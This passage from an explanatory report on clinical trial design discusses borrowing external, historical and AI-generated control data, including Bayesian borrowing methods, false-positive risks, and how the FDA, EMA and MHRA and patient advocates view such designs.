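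Another option is to leave the ratio alone and let the trial end early. The design by He and colleagues, which uses the self-adapting mixture prior, compares treatment with control at planned points and stops enrolling a subgroup once either looks clearly better. They recommend borrowing more cautiously at the interim analysis than at the end. They simulated a heart failure trial with two subgroups, in which historical survival curves were available only for the first. When the historical and trial controls agreed and the treatment worked in both subgroups, power in the first rose from 80% to 89%. Average enrollment in that subgroup fell only slightly, from 353 to 340.

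When the trial's controls had about 36% fewer events than the historical ones, the chance of a false positive in at least one subgroup was 9% to 10% with the self-adapting prior, compared with about 5% without borrowing. It was 16% to 17% with a power prior that ignored the subgroups. Stopping early doesn't remove the increase in false positives that borrowing usually causes, but the self-adapting prior reduces it considerably.

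### What the protocol has to fix

Every design above has settings that can change the result, so the sponsor should fix them before the trial begins:

- The data source, including the date of the extract. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* warns that known historical results can influence the planned size of the new trial as well as the choice of old ones.
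- Eligibility. External patients should meet the trial's own entry criteria, and the protocol should define when their follow-up starts.
- Covariates, and what happens when they are missing. Damone and colleagues kept only external patients with complete records, which excluded a large amount of data.
- The borrowing rule, with all its tuning values. *The REFRACT trial*, a phase 2 platform trial that reuses controls from its earlier rounds, sets the weight at 0.75 in advance. For the example trial's 300 external controls, that weight would assume a typical drift of only a third of a point. It is easier to defend in REFRACT, where the same trial supplies both groups and the investigators expected little change in standard care.
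- The maximum borrowing, stated as a number of patients, since this limits how far drift can move the result.
- The fallback analysis, what triggers it and how much power it has. A sponsor who reports 80% power for the hybrid analysis should also report the 46% or 53% that remains without the external controls.
- Who is blind to the external outcomes. The people who choose the data source, eligibility rules and covariates should see only baseline data where possible. Someone has to compare control outcomes during an adaptive trial, and an independent committee can do that without telling the sponsor the results. REFRACT's data monitoring committee receives the borrowed and current controls side by side, so that it can look for drift as the trial proceeds.

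## What regulators accept

The FDA, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) all start from the randomized trial and expect a sponsor to justify any other design. A protocol that fixes every setting in advance may still not persuade them. Regulators do approve some drugs without a randomized control arm. Yang and colleagues cite a review of selected disease areas that found 45 FDA approvals between 2000 and 2019 that relied on external controls, 80% of them for rare diseases. All three agencies have published much more about using real patients from outside the trial than about using computer-generated ones.

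### When the whole control arm comes from outside

In its 2023 draft guidance, the FDA warns that in many situations an externally controlled trial is unlikely to show credibly that a drug works, and says that sponsors should then choose another design, however rare the disease. According to Yang and colleagues, regulatory precedent favours external controls when doctors know the disease's untreated course well and the drug's effect is too large for plausible bias to explain. The FDA also expects data on individual patients instead of published averages, inclusion criteria fixed in advance, statistical adjustment for bias, and early discussions with the agency, according to the trade publication Clinical Leader (2025).

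The MHRA issued a guideline on 8 December 2026. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Favors In-Trial Controls in Real-World Data Trials* reports that the agency still prefers a fully powered randomized trial and, if a sponsor adds outside data, favours keeping a control group inside the trial. The protocol must be as detailed as one for a conventional trial.

In its May 2025 draft, the MHRA (2025) does not rule out any use of external controls in principle, because it judges whatever data a sponsor submits. It is more likely to accept them when an adequate randomized trial would be unethical, infeasible or much slower, or when the expected effect is large enough to detect despite the bias. Clinical Leader calls this "notably more progressive" than the FDA's position. The tone is more progressive, and perhaps the allowance for delay is too, since almost any trial with fewer patients finishes sooner.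 But the MHRA also expects very convincing results, especially where a randomized trial was possible.

The agencies differ more clearly on timing. The FDA wants sponsors to choose the external controls and the analysis before the trial starts. In its draft, the MHRA also prefers this, but would let a sponsor with a good enough reason add external controls to a trial that is under way or finished. The sponsor must then show that nobody picked the dataset for its poor outcomes. The FDA's position is safer, given how much false positives increased in the simulations described earlier when old trials were chosen by their results.

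Adding external controls late also gives a drug two chances to succeed, which the MHRA warns can raise the type I error rate. Suppose the sponsor of the example trial analyses the randomized patients alone and, if the result is not significant, adds the 300 external controls and tests again. Even with no drift, an ineffective drug would then succeed about 4% of the time instead of 2.5%.

The MHRA suggests repeating the comparison with two or more separate external control groups. Agreement between the results helps rule out a bias that affects only one source. It is less reassuring if all the sources are registries, since none would include the placebo response seen in trial participants.

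### When some randomized controls remain

In its draft, the MHRA prefers a trial with a small randomized control arm and added external controls to a single-arm trial, because the agency can then compare the two control groups. It says that if their results are very different, the sponsor will find it difficult to justify combining them, while similar results give "some reassurance".

The agency doesn't give a numerical threshold for "very different", which matters because a small control arm is often too small to detect moderate drift. The preference for hybrid trials is still sound, but a better reason for it is that investigators can always analyse the randomized patients separately.

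The MHRA also mentions two uses that rely less on external data. External controls could add power for secondary outcomes, while the main comparison uses only the randomized patients. They could also help measure how much patients and doctors change their behaviour because they know they are being observed. The difference between external and randomized controls, otherwise treated as an error to remove, would then be the result of interest.

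The FDA approaches hybrid trials mainly through its guidance on Bayesian methods. In a September 2025 draft on cell and gene therapies, the agency allows Bayesian designs that add outside clinical data to concurrent controls to reduce the number of patients (BioPharm International, 2025). In its broader January 2026 draft on Bayesian methods, the FDA describes two ways to decide whether a trial has succeeded. A sponsor can calibrate the design to a type I error rate, as Rebiotix did for Rebyota, or agree with the agency on a prior and judge the trial directly by the posterior probability that the drug works.

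The choice can determine whether borrowing is worthwhile. Suppose the example trial uses a prior under which drift is typically about 1 point in either direction. The 300 external controls then count as 75 patients.

| Standard for success | Posterior probability required | Power, no drift | False positives, 2-point drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior probability | 97.5% | 85% | 11% |
| Type I error held to 2.5% for drift up to 2 points | 99.5% | 62% | 2.5% |

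Both rows use the same data and prior. Under the second standard, the trial has less power than the 69% it would have without external controls. Under the first, borrowing adds 16 percentage points of power, but the sponsor has to convince the FDA that a typical drift of 1 point is realistic. The dispute then shifts from false positives to the prior, which doctors who know the disease can at least discuss.

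In its draft, the MHRA is more sceptical of the statistics. It cautions that p-values and confidence intervals calculated with external controls may be weaker evidence than usual, and that a significant result may not be enough to show that a treatment works. The agency can therefore reject a result it considers biased, but a sponsor can't calculate in advance what evidence it would accept.

### Predictions used as covariates

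Prognostic adjustment has the clearest approval. In 2022, the EMA qualified PROCOVA, which uses a digital twin's prediction only as a baseline covariate. Qualification means that the agency has accepted a method for a stated purpose, so sponsors need not defend it from scratch in every trial. Yang and colleagues give the conditions:

- The trial is in phase 2 or 3.
- The outcome is continuous, such as a score on a cognitive test.
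- The model learns from data outside the trial.
- The sponsor specifies the model before unblinding.

These terms cover neither the later extension to yes-or-no outcomes nor Bayesian PROCOVA, where a biased twin can shift the estimated effect.

Huxiu's *“AI医生”卖不出去，“AI患者”却已经被标到了260多万* (2026), a Chinese feature on virtual patients, reports that the FDA responded favourably to PROCOVA in 2023. It also says that the method reduced the control arm by 23% in an Alzheimer's trial and by 38% in a Parkinson's trial. These figures sound better than the ones given earlier, partly because they count only control patients. If a trial planned two equal arms and takes the whole gain from the control arm, then

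new control arm / planned control arm = (1 − R²)/(1 + R²).

A 23% reduction needs an R² of only 0.13 and cuts the total number of patients by about 12%. The Parkinson's figure corresponds to an R² of 0.23 and a total reduction of 19%. Both R² values are within the range that Schuler and colleagues expect from a good model.

The EMA is less far along with external controls that supply outcomes. It plans a reflection paper, which sets out the agency's thinking on an unsettled subject. On its page for *Development of a reflection paper on the use of external controls*, the EMA says it finalized the paper's scope after a workshop in November 2025. The paper will discuss when external controls could provide pivotal evidence, the main basis for an approval, and when they could only support it. The EMA allows for data from other trials, routine care or "other data sources", which leaves open whether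 those sources could include a generated cohort.

### AI-generated controls

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on the credibility of AI models that support decisions about drugs. A sponsor starts by stating the question the model will help answer and the model's "context of use", the exact role it will play. The sponsor then assesses the risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. A riskier use needs stronger evidence that the model works. The FDA encourages sponsors to discuss their plans with it early.

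This framework can place the same digital twin at either end of the scale, depending on how the trial uses it. An inaccurate twin only reduces the trial's power if it serves as a covariate, but it biases the result if it replaces the control arm. Replacing the control arm clearly calls for stronger evidence, but the framework sets out a process without specifying how much evidence is enough. Accuracy on past patients is the obvious evidence, but it can't reveal drift in the new trial.

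The MHRA's May 2025 draft guideline excluded from its scope "synthetic or virtual control arms comprising simulated patient data" and trials that use simulation in place of patients. EconoTimes' account of the final guideline mentions neither an exclusion nor any rules for simulated control arms.

China has encouraged the technology, though apparently for a more modest purpose. According to Yicai Global's *Digital Twins Push Into Clinical Trials, but Data, Regulation Hold the Key* (2026), the National Medical Products Administration and three other government departments issued a document in June 2026 that encourages using virtual patients to simulate and optimize plans before real trials. A sponsor might use them to compare eligibility rules, for example. Nothing in the article's description of the document would allow a sponsor to leave control patients out of the real trial.

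Both news accounts draw on the same article by Health Insight, a Chinese outlet, and present the document as part of a shift that includes the FDA. Five days earlier, the FDA had issued general principles for model-informed drug development, which allow evidence from models to supplement other evidence. Model-informed drug development covers much more than digital twins, including the mathematical models that companies use to choose doses, so the principles only weakly support generated control arms. Huxiu quotes a pseudonymous industry veteran who says regulators have not defined how much clinical evidence digital twins may replace, or by what standard. He thinks most companies can use digital twins only in very early research.

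A sponsor who wanted to submit a generated control arm would have to settle basic questions with the agency case by case, such as how to count generated patients. Yang and colleagues suggest using multiple imputation to account for the generative model's uncertainty. The analyst generates several cohorts, analyses each one, and includes the variation between their results in the standard error.

Multiple imputation captures the uncertainty from the training data only if the analyst refits the model for each generated cohort, for instance on a fresh resample of the training patients. Suppose a model trained on the example trial's 300 external controls generates cohorts of 10,000. If the same fitted model produces every cohort, their averages differ by only about 0.1 points, while the uncertainty from the 300 training patients is 0.58 points. An agency that asked only for multiple imputation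 could receive an analysis done with or without refitting.

Regulators would also need to decide whether a match with an old trial counts as validation, and who may choose among several generators. Yang and colleagues propose holding AI-generated control arms to the same standard as real external controls, which would answer some questions. For example, the MHRA prefers external controls from the same period as the trial, so a model trained on ten-year-old records would fall short no matter how recently it generated its patients.

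### The two-condition rule

Yang and colleagues also offer a general rule for deciding what a combined analysis can claim. It is a proposal from three statisticians, one at a university and two at drug companies, and not a regulation. The rule asks two questions:

- **Anchor.** Does the analysis still contain a randomized comparison for the effect it estimates?
- **Assumption.** Did the investigators specify the key assumption in advance, and can they probe it with knowledge of the disease, a direct test or a planned sensitivity analysis?

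If a randomized trial is feasible and ethical, primary evidence must meet two conditions. First, randomization alone must be enough to identify the effect. Second, any borrowing rule must limit the bias that outside data can introduce. An analysis that meets only the second condition can be supportive. One that fails the second is exploratory, meaning it can suggest a hypothesis but not confirm it.

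The table applies the rule to the four positions, assuming that the sponsor could have run a randomized trial and planned the analysis properly. It divides the fourth position in two.

| Use of outside data | Randomized comparison? | Can the assumption be probed? | Strongest role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prognostic covariate | Yes | Randomization is sufficient | Primary |
| Bayesian discount | Yes | Partly, against the randomized controls | Primary if the prior limits bias, otherwise supportive |
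| Testing, selecting or correcting | Yes | Partly, against the randomized controls | Primary if the method limits bias, otherwise supportive |
| Replacement with external patients | No | Only indirectly | Supportive |
| Replacement with AI-generated controls | No | Not at present | Exploratory |

Regulators rank these uses in much the same order. The EMA has qualified the first, the FDA has approved a drug with the help of the second, and the MHRA prefers any of the first three to the fourth.

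It is hard to decide what counts as limiting bias, because Yang and colleagues give no number. A power prior with a fixed weight of 0.5 presumably doesn't qualify, because it shifts the example trial's estimate by 0.6 points for every point of drift, with no upper limit. The thresholding estimator described earlier has a limit, because its control mean always stays within 0.87 points of the randomized mean. But a bias of 0.87 points would raise the false positive rate of an ordinary trial-only test from 2.5% to about 10%. A regulator could reasonably accept that limit for one disease and reject it for another.

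The rule is more lenient when a disease is so rare or severe that randomization is infeasible or unethical. An external control arm can then provide primary evidence if the assumption meets the second condition, doctors know the disease's natural course well, and the effect is very large. Suppose a study compares 300 treated patients with 300 external controls, and experts think drift could be as large as 5 points, or half a standard deviation. The estimated benefit would have to exceed 6.6 points, which is 5 for drift plus 1.6 for chance. The example trial's drug, with a true effect of 3 points, would almost never show a benefit that large.

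The same external control arm could therefore support approval if randomization isn't feasible, but would be no more than supportive evidence if it is.

### The objection on behalf of patients

CLL Society's *Petition for rulemaking* (2026), filed by an American organization for people with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, asks the FDA to stop treating the feasibility of a randomized trial as the threshold question. A feasible randomized trial may still be a poor choice for patients who are deteriorating quickly. Under the proposed rules, the FDA would choose controls, outcomes and statistical plans to suit the disease, with advice from researchers, clinicians and patients who have experience of it. The legal standard for approval would stay the same.

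The USC Schaeffer Center's *Recommendation 2 Advance Innovation for Rare Disease* (2025) urges the FDA to allow more external controls in rare diseases. When the FDA asked for comments on statistics in rare disease trials, the responses were mostly about flexibility, but a few asked it to reconsider its focus on randomized trials, according to RAPS's *Docket commenters call for flexibility in rare disease trial design and evidence*.

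Regulators already make exceptions, but other explanations for a benefit still have to be ruled out. In February 2026, the FDA published a draft on individualized therapies, which may treat only a handful of people with a particular genetic change. Xtalks' *FDA Outlines Evidence Expectations for Individualized Therapies When Trials Aren't Feasible* reports that the agency may accept a comparison with well-documented natural history in some situations. The usual course of the disease, or other treatments, should not reasonably explain the benefit. AJMC (2026) adds that the findings must be strong enough to rule out chance.

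The MHRA goes a little further towards the critics' position. Its draft gives an example of a suitable trial with external controls: one in a rare disease, where a registry is currently following patients on standard care. Randomization there might be inappropriate or impossible, or the patient community might simply be averse to it. Accepting that aversion comes close to treating patients' preferences as a reason in themselves not to randomize.

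These exceptions answer the objection fairly well for very rare diseases and very large effects. They do little for patients with a more common fatal disease and a drug of modest benefit, who are the most likely to spend a trial in the control arm. The argument for strict rules in their case is still that nobody yet knows whether the drug works, and that a biased single-arm trial could lead many later patients to take a useless drug.

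The petition's request for disease experts is easier to grant than its opponents might fear. Every borrowing method depends on a judgement about how large the drift could be, and people who have treated the disease for years are better placed to make that judgement than anyone applying a general rule. They could also conclude that care has improved too much for the old controls to be useful.

The USC Schaeffer Center also objects that developers can't predict how the FDA will apply its requirements, though it acknowledges that the agency has been pragmatic about evidence for rare diseases. It asks the FDA to finalize its draft guidance. Without that predictability, the sponsor of a hybrid trial may learn only after shrinking the control arm that the FDA won't accept the borrowing.
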